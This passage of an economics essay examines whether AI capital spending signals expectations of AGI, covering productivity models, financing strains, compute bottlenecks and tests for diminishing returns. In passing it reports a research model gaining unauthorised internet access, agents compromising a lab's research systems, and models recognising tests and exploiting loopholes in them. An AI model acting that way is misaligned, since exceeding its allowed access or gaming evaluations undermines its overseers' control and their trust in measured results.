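Even the moderate scenario's GDP gain is nearly eight times Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.7% over ten years. However, his figure is for total factor productivity, which excludes the output that comes from having more capital, while GDP includes it. With capital held fixed, the first jump raises the AI sector's output by 93%, or about 2.9% of GDP, which is roughly four times Acemoglu's estimate.

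Acemoglu also used a different method, basing his estimate on which tasks AI could help with, while the Wachters don't examine tasks. If the two estimates disagree, managers may know something that Acemoglu missed, or they may be too optimistic.

The model behind the GDP figures also simplifies by adding the AI sector's new output to the economy and leaving all other output unchanged. If customers paid for AI by buying less of something else, GDP would rise by less. But the model also leaves out any gains to customers beyond what they pay, and Wachter acknowledged that this makes its estimates too low.

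### Testing the assumptions

The 2027 capex figure is the weakest, because no company had issued formal guidance for that year. The Wachters used signed contracts, leases and revenue forecasts to estimate it at $1,090 billion, or 44% of the total. The table shows how the implied jump changes if their formula uses other assumptions.

| Assumption | Implied jump in productivity |
|---|---|
| The Wachters' assumptions | 2.7 times |
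| Capex in 2027 stays at the 2026 level | 2.4 times |
| The calculation stops at the end of 2026 | 2.0 times |
| Capital depreciates by 15% a year | 2.2 times |
| Half of 2022 capex had nothing to do with AI, and that half never grew | 4.4 times |

In the last row, taking out spending unrelated to AI makes the jump larger because the AI sector starts out half as big, so the same added investment is a larger proportional increase. But the companies still add $1,047 billion of capital, and the effect on GDP hardly changes. The 5% is therefore less sensitive to the baseline than the 2.7.

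A more serious problem is that the model leaves out ordinary growth in capex. If the companies' older businesses would have needed 15% more capex each year anyway, that growth would account for about $270 billion of the spending from 2024 to 2027, or 15% of the amount above the 2022 level.

The model's timing is also unrealistic, because companies expand only in 2024, while most of the actual spending comes in 2026 and 2027. Newer equipment has had less time to wear out, so the stock at the end of 2027 should be larger than the model implies. Adding each year's capex and subtracting 25% depreciation gives about $2.2 trillion, 3.5 times the starting level. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for this correction.

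The 50% yearly chance of further jumps has no basis in the investment data. Wachter said that "nobody knows" whether there will be more, and that a coin flip is the most uncertain assumption available. But not knowing a probability doesn't make it 50%. If the Wachters had assumed a 50% chance every month instead of every year, another jump within a year would have been almost certain. The average gain in GDP across the three scenarios is about 26% with a 50% yearly chance, but less than 9% with a 10% yearly chance.

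After 2030 they use a yearly chance of 4%, which they derive from share prices. They calculate that the price of the S&P 500 implies dividend growth of about 7% a year and assume that the AI sector grows at that rate. The index includes banks, oil companies and supermarkets, so this is a weak basis for predicting jumps in AI.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as tail scenarios. That seems right, because the 5% figure is at least tied to investment, while the 20% and 58% figures depend mostly on the coin flips.

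### The same spending under different beliefs

Companies might also build now because of a jump that they think could happen later. The Wachters' model allows for this. If managers see a probability p that productivity will be multiplied by m next year, the capital they want today rises by a factor of

(1 − p + p × m^(2/3))^(3/2)

Several quite different beliefs therefore lead to the same 2.7-fold increase in capital:

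| How much productivity has already risen | What managers think could happen next year |
|---|---|
| 2.7 times | Nothing further |
| 1.9 times | 50% chance of another 1.9-fold jump |
| Not at all | 50% chance of a 4.9-fold jump |
| Not at all | 10% chance of a 33-fold jump |

A manager with the last of these beliefs thinks a breakthrough next year is unlikely but would be valuable enough to justify preparing for it. We can't tell from the investment data whether a manager believes this or expects steady sales of today's models. Building early may also teach a company how to build and run large data centres, and Windfall Trust mentions an argument by the economist Andrew Caplin that AI capex helps companies learn in this way.

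None of the beliefs in the table needs to involve AGI. The Wachters compare their results with Dario Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which they interpret as 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year. That is about 22 times the AI sector's output after the first jump, which is the only jump that the spending up to 2027 requires. Reaching $52 trillion would take roughly three more jumps of the same size.

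If companies were sure that AI would soon do all human work, they would have reason to spend far more than they do. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, mainly because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and automation could capture much of that. The five hyperscalers together spent about 1.5% of Epoch's figure on capex that year. Nobody could have bought $25 trillion of chips in 2025, so the gap doesn't prove that these companies reject the idea of AGI, but it does show that spending is a poor measure of how strongly a company believes in it.

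In February 2026, weeks after Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, Patel asked him why he wasn't buying more compute if AGI was imminent. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue could top $1 trillion a year if it kept growing tenfold, but that the company would go bankrupt if he bought $1 trillion of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion. His budget depended on when customers would pay, which could be well after the technology worked.

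### Rivals and customers

A company may also spend to protect a business it already has. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a 2024 essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as defending a $250 billion cloud market in which each company's spending increases push the others to follow. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute similarly attributes much of the spending to companies racing to be among the first whose AI products customers adopt.

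Suppose two cloud companies can each build AI data centres for $150 billion. If only one builds, it takes business worth $200 billion from the other. Each company is then $50 billion better off building, whatever its rival does. So both build, neither gains customers, and each ends up $150 billion poorer than if neither had built. Together they have invested $300 billion, even though neither expected AI to enlarge the market.

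The Wachters accept that a race could cause companies to invest too much. They recalculated the jump for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor, and got values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This accounts for companies that all hope to win the same new customers, but not for defensive spending, because companies in the model invest only to produce more and never to avoid losing what they have.

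Customer demand for capacity is a simpler explanation for the investment. In its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet reported strong demand from businesses for AI infrastructure, and Amazon said it was investing to support "demand for AI and core services". The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) quotes both.

Some of that demand comes from the AI labs. The Wachters based their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on its agreements to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of capacity and Anthropic with 5. To build for those customers, Amazon has to believe that they will pay, but it doesn't need a view on AGI. Several of the five hyperscalers' budgets depend on the expectations of the same two labs and their investors, so the budgets don't represent five independent judgments about AGI.

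### What optimism does to investment

The San Francisco Fed's study also tested whether companies that are optimistic about AI invest more. The researchers scored the earnings calls of American public companies by finding the sentences about AI, subtracting the number of negative words in them from the number of positive words, and dividing by the total number of sentences in the call. They called a company "AI positive" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average since 2012. Almost 25% of companies were AI positive by the third quarter of 2025, compared with nearly none in 2016.

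In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by the rest. AI-positive companies accounted for all the growth in capital spending since early 2024, while spending by the others fell slightly. But the largest companies contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points of growth in 2025, and most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

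Hundreds of companies spoke well of AI without investing much more, so optimism alone isn't enough to produce heavy spending. Unlike the rest, the four big spenders have cloud or advertising businesses that can use the data centres. The spending could also be causing the optimism, since an executive who has just spent $30 billion on AI in a quarter has good reason to sound positive about it to shareholders. Nor does the study test belief in AGI, because its search terms include "machine learning" and "ChatGPT" but not "AGI".

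Optimistic investors can also make capital cheaper. In the Wachters' model, if the required return fell from 15% to 10%, companies would want 22% more capital without any change in productivity. The implied jump would then be 2.2 instead of 2.7. But cheap capital can't explain the whole increase, because the required return would have to fall to about −4%, meaning investors would accept losing money every year.

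### Caballero's model of a useful mistake

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, MIT economist Caballero (2026) studies a boom in which investors overestimate their returns and asks whether the capital they pay for could still outlast the boom.

In his model, AI capital does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. They save more as they get richer, and the extra saving lowers the return they require. The economy can settle wherever the yearly payout on a unit of capital equals the cost of holding it:

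payout = q × (depreciation + ρ ÷ (1 + θ × q × capital))

Here q is the price at which new investment just replaces worn-out capital, ρ measures the owners' impatience, and θ measures how strongly wealth makes them want to save. If θ is zero, the cost of holding capital is constant and the economy normally has only one resting point. If θ is positive, the cost falls as capital grows, while the payout stays level over a certain range because AI supplies the extra labour that new machines need. The economy can then have two stable states, one with little capital and one with a lot, separated by a threshold.

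Rational investors who start in the low state stay there. The high state would support itself once the economy reached it, but no rational share price leads to it from below. An overestimate of returns can supply the push, because it raises share prices and makes companies invest more. As the hoped-for returns fail to appear, the mistaken belief fades according to

excess return expected after t years = starting belief ÷ (1 + h × t)

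where h is the speed of learning. If investors start by expecting an extra 6 percentage points a year and h is 0.5, they still expect 3 points after two years and 2 points after four. If h is 2, they expect only 1.2 points after two years.

The result depends on whether capital passes the threshold before the belief becomes too weak to support the boom. If it does, share prices still fall from their peak, but the capital remains and wages end up higher, though workers receive a smaller share of income. If investors learn too quickly, prices crash and capital shrinks to its old level. In either case, investors bear the losses and wages don't fall below their starting point.

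Caballero doesn't claim that the AI boom will pass such a threshold, and he hasn't fitted the model to data. Workers are protected in the model because he assumes that AI and ordinary capital expand together and that nobody becomes unemployed. Fast depreciation is also a problem, because chips that last four or five years leave less behind after a crash than railways did.

In the model, investment booms without any jump in productivity, so an economist who applied the Wachters' method to it would infer a jump that never happened. The Wachters recognise this problem and list a bubble among the reasons managers could be wrong.

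Other evidence doesn't yet settle which account is closer to the truth. The Wachters say the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data". American productivity has grown by about 2.5% recently, but CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. That isn't strong evidence against AI, because heavy investment in technologies of this kind typically comes before measurable gains, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes.

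Bond yields are further evidence. In the Wachters' model, interest rates rise because people who expect to be richer save less. Caballero cites a study by Andrews and Farboodi, which found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI releases. This fits Caballero's model better than the Wachters', although yields fall for many other reasons.

### How much the spending should change anyone's mind

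Even allowing for the other explanations, the spending is fairly strong evidence about how companies expect AI to affect their profits. They would hardly invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year unless they expected to make a lot of money from AI, or to lose a lot without it.

They are weaker evidence that managers expect AGI. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% probability that a hyperscaler's managers expect AGI by 2030. If they do, a budget this large might be 90% likely. If they don't, competition, customer orders and cheap capital might still make it 60% likely. After seeing the budget, the outsider should raise the probability to

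(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

If such a budget were only 10% likely without a belief in AGI, the answer would be 69%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the inference depends mostly on how well ordinary business motives explain the spending. Those motives explain it quite well at Amazon or Microsoft. They explain less of it at a lab whose founders set out to build AGI, but those founders had announced their belief before they spent the money.

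Even if it were certain that managers expect AGI, they could still be wrong. If they have seen convincing results from unreleased models, those results are the evidence, and the budget is at most a hint that such results exist. It would be circular to use the Wachters' model as evidence that the investment is rational. Wachter agreed in the Capitol Forum call that rational investment was an "a priori assumption".

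## What could stop the growth in spending before the question is answered?

Whatever managers believe about AGI, they can keep raising their budgets only while they can find the money and suppliers can deliver the equipment. If money or equipment ran short, spending would slow for reasons unrelated to whether scaling works.

### When cash runs short

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Platformonomics. More than half of the fall came in the last three months.

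In June, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth in the hyperscalers' capex (about 70% a year) and operating cash flow (about 23%). The table shows when each company's free cash flow would reach zero if those trends continued, alongside the third-quarter results in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

| | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Epoch's date for reaching zero |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
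| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine but would have been negative without it. Microsoft looks healthier partly because it relies more on finance leases.

Negative free cash flow makes the companies dependent on outside investors, though it doesn't mean the investment has failed. Cloud revenue in the same quarter grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google, and Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). If capex and operating cash flow started equal and kept growing at Epoch's rates, operating cash flow would cover 72% of capex after one year and 52% after two. 王 reports that S&P expects Amazon, Microsoft,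 Google, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by about 2029.

Shareholders may lose patience before the question is answered. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its results, their largest one-day drop since the company went public, and Meta's fell 7%.

### Bonds, leases and guarantees

The five hyperscalers' new borrowing rose from 9% of capex in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). Four of them could borrow much more, since each owes no more than about a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle is in a weaker position, and in July S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Many bond funds can't hold anything rated below that.

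Companies can also rent data centres that private lenders have paid for. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that don't yet appear as debts on the five companies' balance sheets. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* cites a lower Moody's figure of over $500 billion. Oracle has committed to leases of 15 to 19 years, while computing contracts with OpenAI, its main customer, typically run for five to eight, so Oracle could owe rent long after OpenAI has left.

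Suppliers sometimes guarantee their customers' debts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a loan of $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum loss of $29 billion. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion of the loan is not guaranteed, is repaid last and pays 8.5%.

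Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the whole loan was outstanding, and the equipment sold for $14 billion. The guaranteed lenders would get all of that, Broadcom would owe them another $16 billion, and the other lenders would lose everything. The equipment would probably sell for a low price, because Anthropic is most likely to default when there is too much computing for sale. Broadcom would also lose a customer.

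If Anthropic defaulted, Google would lose in several ways at once, because it sells Anthropic computing, owns some of its shares and partly guarantees the rent on five data centres being built for it. Shareholdings can also fall sharply in value without a default. According to 王, such falls were the main reason Alphabet's net profit dropped by about 25% in the third quarter.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The Information, however, describes capital as the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies. Both could be right, since few small cloud companies have Google or Broadcom to guarantee their debts. The Anthropic loans also date from a period of rapid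 growth, so they are weak evidence of what lenders would do in a downturn.

### Power, chips, memory and time

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a lab must wait for new compute at different levels of investment.

| Investment in compute | What has to happen | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 |
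| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds roughly a year to the wait. Cautious investors build in stages and want to see what one stage earns before paying for the next, so longer waits slow investment. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch allows for longer waits and puts the date at about 2035. Adding a year for each tenfold increase from $15 billion gives only about 2032, so the 2035 date depends on Epoch's assumption that delays accumulate. Epoch also accepts that the effect could be half as large, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just 122 days.

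The labs haven't slowed down yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Growth in the world's new computing capacity did fall, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowing since then.

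The leading labs' compute can grow faster than the world's supply of AI compute only if they take a larger share of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs with 20% of the world's AI compute grow a third faster than the total and hold about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require AI capex to more than double every year. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring capex to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

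Shortages can also make spending rise faster than compute. FactSet expects the hyperscalers to spend $380 billion on processors and servers in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, partly because a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need has raised prices.

Training data looked less likely to run out by 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that text, images, video and audio would be enough for a training run of at least 6 × 10²⁸ operations, 6,000 times the low estimate of GPT-4o's training compute. The upper end of Epoch's range was more than 3,000 times higher, so the estimate is very rough.

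Predictions of a slowdown have been premature before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an older report that further progress would require relying less on increases in compute.

### What a compute slowdown might cost in years

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs ever more experiments to keep up the same rate of improvement. In the long run this gives

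growth in algorithms = r × growth in experimental compute

growth in horizon = g × (1 + r) × growth in research and training compute

where growth means the number of doublings per year. Here r measures how much experiments improve algorithms, and g measures how much the horizon rises with effective training compute. If compute doubles half as often, so does the horizon.

The paper puts g at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. Ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms would then make the horizon 2.8 times as long, much more than the 50% increase implied by the Chinchilla constants and independent errors. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments would make it 7.7 times as long.

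To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with compute at about the same rate in both, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive evidence.

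The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, published in September 2025, and assumes that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows after about 2028, and AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, as results from the largest models tentatively suggested, a week-long horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years later than on the old trend, instead of two.

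OpenAI has since raised its plans, but they still imply a slowdown. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In July, it projected spending $750 billion in the years to 2030, which would require spending to grow about 57% a year after 2026. With chips becoming roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, computing power would double annually, whereas it recently quadrupled. If research kept its share of the compute, horizons under the paper's rule would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

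### How the forecast compares with later data

Progress since then has been faster than the paper's trend. METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The latest estimate is roughly tenfold growth a year. Compute and horizons had previously grown at nearly the same rate, so the rule would require compute to grow about tenfold a year too. OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch expected similar growth in 2026. Better methods, especially reinforcement learning, probably explain much of the difference, though some of those gains may not be repeatable.

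GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On the old trend, a 40-hour horizon would have arrived around the start of 2028, but models reached it in autumn 2026. A month of work, about 167 hours, is two more doublings away. Even if each doubling took fourteen months, that horizon would arrive in 2029, so the paper's estimate of 2033 now looks too late for tasks like METR's.

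The measurements are noisy, however. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours on that set, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Real work is also harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of horizons at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or nearly three years at the old pace. So even if a compute slowdown came too late to delay success on month-long test tasks, it could still delay AI that reliably does a month of ordinary research.

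The paper's most debatable assumption is that only compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. Including human researchers' labour changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than human staff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance AI could keep speeding up its own development without more hardware.

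METR studied this question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the best evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

### What a forced slowdown would reveal

Laws and safety pauses could also slow AI development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A pause that short needn't affect construction, but a long one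 could leave data centres underused.

A long slowdown would be a useful experiment, whatever caused it. Suppose the labs' research and training compute stopped growing altogether. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. A simplified version has algorithms improving at the paper's estimated 3.5-fold a year when growth stops, and new ideas becoming harder to find in proportion to past progress. The horizon after t years, as a multiple of its starting level, is then

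(1 + 1.25 × t)^0.45

| Years after compute stops growing | If progress depends on compute | If horizons still double every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 5 | 2.4 times | 380 times |

A year of modest gains would therefore prove little, because even the compute-driven model predicts some. If horizons were ten times as long after two years, earlier gains must have owed more to methods than to spending, and the labs could probably have made many of them with smaller budgets. If horizons had not even doubled, the result would suggest that compute had been driving progress, though critics might say it showed that scaling had failed.

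The experiment would work only if compute stopped growing. Flat capital spending wouldn't stop that growth, because companies would still be adding chips faster than they retired old ones, and each new generation would do more work per dollar. The labs could also move computers from serving customers to research. A financial crisis would be an especially poor test, since labs that couldn't pay for chips would probably lose researchers too.

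## What evidence would show that returns had diminished, or that enough had been spent?

People who say that scaling has run its course mean different things. Some mean that each additional dollar buys less than the one before, and researchers can look for such diminishing returns without waiting for a slowdown. Others mean that additional spending no longer pays for itself, or that present methods couldn't produce AGI at any price. Someone could also say that companies have spent enough because AGI has already arrived.

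Diminishing returns, failure to reach AGI, and financial loss could each occur without the others. Altman accepts that each dollar buys less intelligence than the last, and he still wants to spend more. A method that could never reach AGI might be profitable for decades. A lab could also reach AGI and lose money on it if several rivals reached it in the same month.

### When to stop

The standard rule in economics is to keep spending while the next dollar brings in more than a dollar, and to stop where

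marginal benefit = marginal cost

Suppose a lab's total benefit, in billions of dollars, is 40 × ln(spending). Every doubling of the budget then adds the same $28 billion.

| Budget rises from | Extra cost | Extra benefit | Benefit per added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $20 billion | $10 billion | $28 billion | $2.77 |
| $20 billion to $40 billion | $20 billion | $28 billion | $1.39 |
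| $40 billion to $80 billion | $40 billion | $28 billion | $0.69 |

Each additional dollar brings a benefit of 40 ÷ spending dollars, with spending measured in billions, so returns diminish from the start. The lab should stop at $40 billion, where an additional dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit. If it stopped at $10 billion because returns were diminishing, it would miss about $25 billion of net gain. If customers came to value the same models twice as highly, the stopping point would rise to $80 billion. Halving the price of compute wouldn't change the stopping point, because the lab would spend the same $40 billion and get twice the compute.

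Whether enough has been spent depends on the date and on whose benefit counts. A government deciding whether to encourage data centres should include customers' gains and any harms to other people, both of which a lab's shareholders can ignore.

The prospect of AGI makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a lab thinks another $100 billion has a 5% chance of producing something worth $3 trillion. The expected benefit is $150 billion, so the lab should spend the money. If the chance is 3%, the expected benefit is $90 billion and the lab shouldn't. This year's revenue can't show which probability is right, so tests of capability matter even to people who care only about profit.

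### Models that differ only in compute

A lab could isolate the effect of compute by training four models that differ only in compute, each using ten times as much as the one before, and testing them all on the same unfamiliar tasks. If the largest run cost $500 million, the three smaller ones would add about $56 million, or 11%. Labs already train small models to predict how large ones will perform, so they probably have much of this data, but they publish very little of it.

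The odds of success are a better way to compare results than percentages, which have to flatten near 100%. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, and so does going from 90% to about 96%. If three successive tenfold increases in compute tripled the odds, then doubled them, then raised them by half, each gain would be smaller than the last. Even a steady tripling would usually count as diminishing returns per dollar, since each step costs ten times as much as the one before. The dispute about a "wall" is mostly about whether the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is shrinking.

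Odds only partly solve the problem. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. On a test of making scientific discoveries, going from never succeeding to succeeding once in a hundred attempts could matter more than all the later gains. A claim that capability gains are shrinking should therefore hold on several kinds of task before anyone relies on it. Money does have a common unit, so it is easier in principle to find out whether spending pays.

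The tasks also have to include some that the model can't do, because otherwise METR can't put an upper limit on its ability, as Understanding AI explains. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR has since added much longer and more open-ended ones. A model might also raise its score without becoming more useful. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. If larger models are better at finding loopholes, the comparison will exaggerate the value of compute.

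One way round this is to measure what people achieve with the models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked roughly 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment prevented better researchers from choosing the better model. But the two models differ in methods as well as compute, and the experiment covered only one task. Repeating it with models that differed only in compute would show how much the extra compute helped the people using them.

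### Time horizon per tenfold increase in research compute

Comparing models trained the same way leaves out a large part of what labs buy, because most research compute goes on finding better methods. A broader test would compare the growth of time horizons with the growth of all the compute a lab uses for research and training, including failed experiments:

gain per tenfold = (new horizon ÷ old horizon)^(1 ÷ log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute))

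If the answer is below 10, each unit of compute adds fewer hours than the one before. The estimates by Whitfill and colleagues imply about 7.7 on the older trend, which would mean mildly diminishing returns.

Horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. If the leading labs' research compute grew fourfold a year, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied horizons by about 46. The growth of research compute is uncertain, but threefold growth would give a factor of about 125, and sixfold growth about 19. This test would show diminishing returns only if research compute had grown more than tenfold in a year, and nothing in Epoch AI's estimates suggests that it did.

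This is good evidence against the claim that progress has stalled, but it attributes all of the improvement to compute. Some of the improvement came from researchers' own ideas, from work that rivals had published, and from running models for longer on each problem. A few years of unusually productive ideas would look the same as high returns to compute. It would be sensible to wait until research compute has risen tenfold, which takes about 20 months at fourfold growth a year, before concluding that the gain has changed.

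Only the labs know how much compute they use for research. METR measures time horizons, but it warns that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models, since it sometimes skips releases or publishes late. Labs also keep some models private. If horizons double every 3.6 months, holding back the best model for three months makes the longest horizon look 44% shorter than it is. Delays can also have causes unrelated to returns. For example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents had compromised its research systems.

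The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also a problem. ErnestScribbler found that taking account of people's failed attempts makes horizons 28% to 47% longer. That alone needn't affect the growth rate, but METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this. METR's tasks may also differ from ordinary work. According to Naam, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If that gap keeps widening, the internal figure will be the better one.

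### Revenue per dollar of added capacity

The commercial version of the test divides the increase in a lab's revenue by the increase in its compute costs. Anthropic's added revenue per added dollar of compute fell from about $3 in the second quarter of 2026 to about $1.25 in the third, which would count as diminishing returns if it lasted. Evidence that Anthropic had spent too much would be added revenue that stayed below the full added cost of earning it, including compute and staff, preferably for at least four quarters.

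Anthropic now has to publish accounts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. OpenAI doesn't have to. The hyperscalers report their capital spending in detail but usually combine AI revenue with other sales.

Price cuts can make revenue a misleading measure of what AI spending produces. Suppose a lab lowers its prices by 40% and customers use its models 50% more. Revenue falls by 10%, so the added capacity seems to have had a negative return. The return to shareholders has fallen, but customers are getting more, and the models may be better too. During a shortage, high prices can have the opposite effect, making each new data centre look more productive than it will be once supply catches up. Publishing the volume of use alongside revenue would help to distinguish changes in price from changes in use.

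Labs use some of their computing capacity themselves, and that capacity earns no revenue. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day at list prices, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That compute may lead to a better model next year, so comparing spending and returns over a single quarter will understate its value. Comparing them over a longer period reduces the problem but takes longer to show that too much has been spent.

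### A ceiling below AGI

It is much harder to show that a method couldn't reach AGI at any price. Suppose models score 20 on a scale with no maximum, and three tenfold increases in compute add 16, 12 and 9 points. If each gain continues to be three-quarters of the one before, the score will never exceed 84. But if the third gain is 9.6 instead, and the gains follow the series 48/3, 48/4, 48/5 and so on, the score has no limit and passes 84 with the eighth tenfold increase.

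After a thousandfold increase in compute, the two families of models are at 57 and 57.6. Few tests of AI are accurate enough to tell them apart. The difference also has little practical importance, because eight tenfold increases multiply compute by 100 million. A finding that AGI is out of reach at any price someone could pay is therefore easier to support and more useful than a finding that it is out of reach at any price at all.

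The best candidates for such a ceiling are tasks that depend on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results are evidence against the claim that AGI is already here. They don't establish a ceiling, because results from one point in time can't show whether performance is still improving. The case for a ceiling would be quite strong if models still produced nothing useful on such tasks after another hundredfold increase in research compute, while their scores on checkable tasks kept rising, but it would apply only to the methods the labs had tried.

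### The $100 billion definition

No one can say that the goal has been reached without defining it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more exact definition for their agreement, because Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

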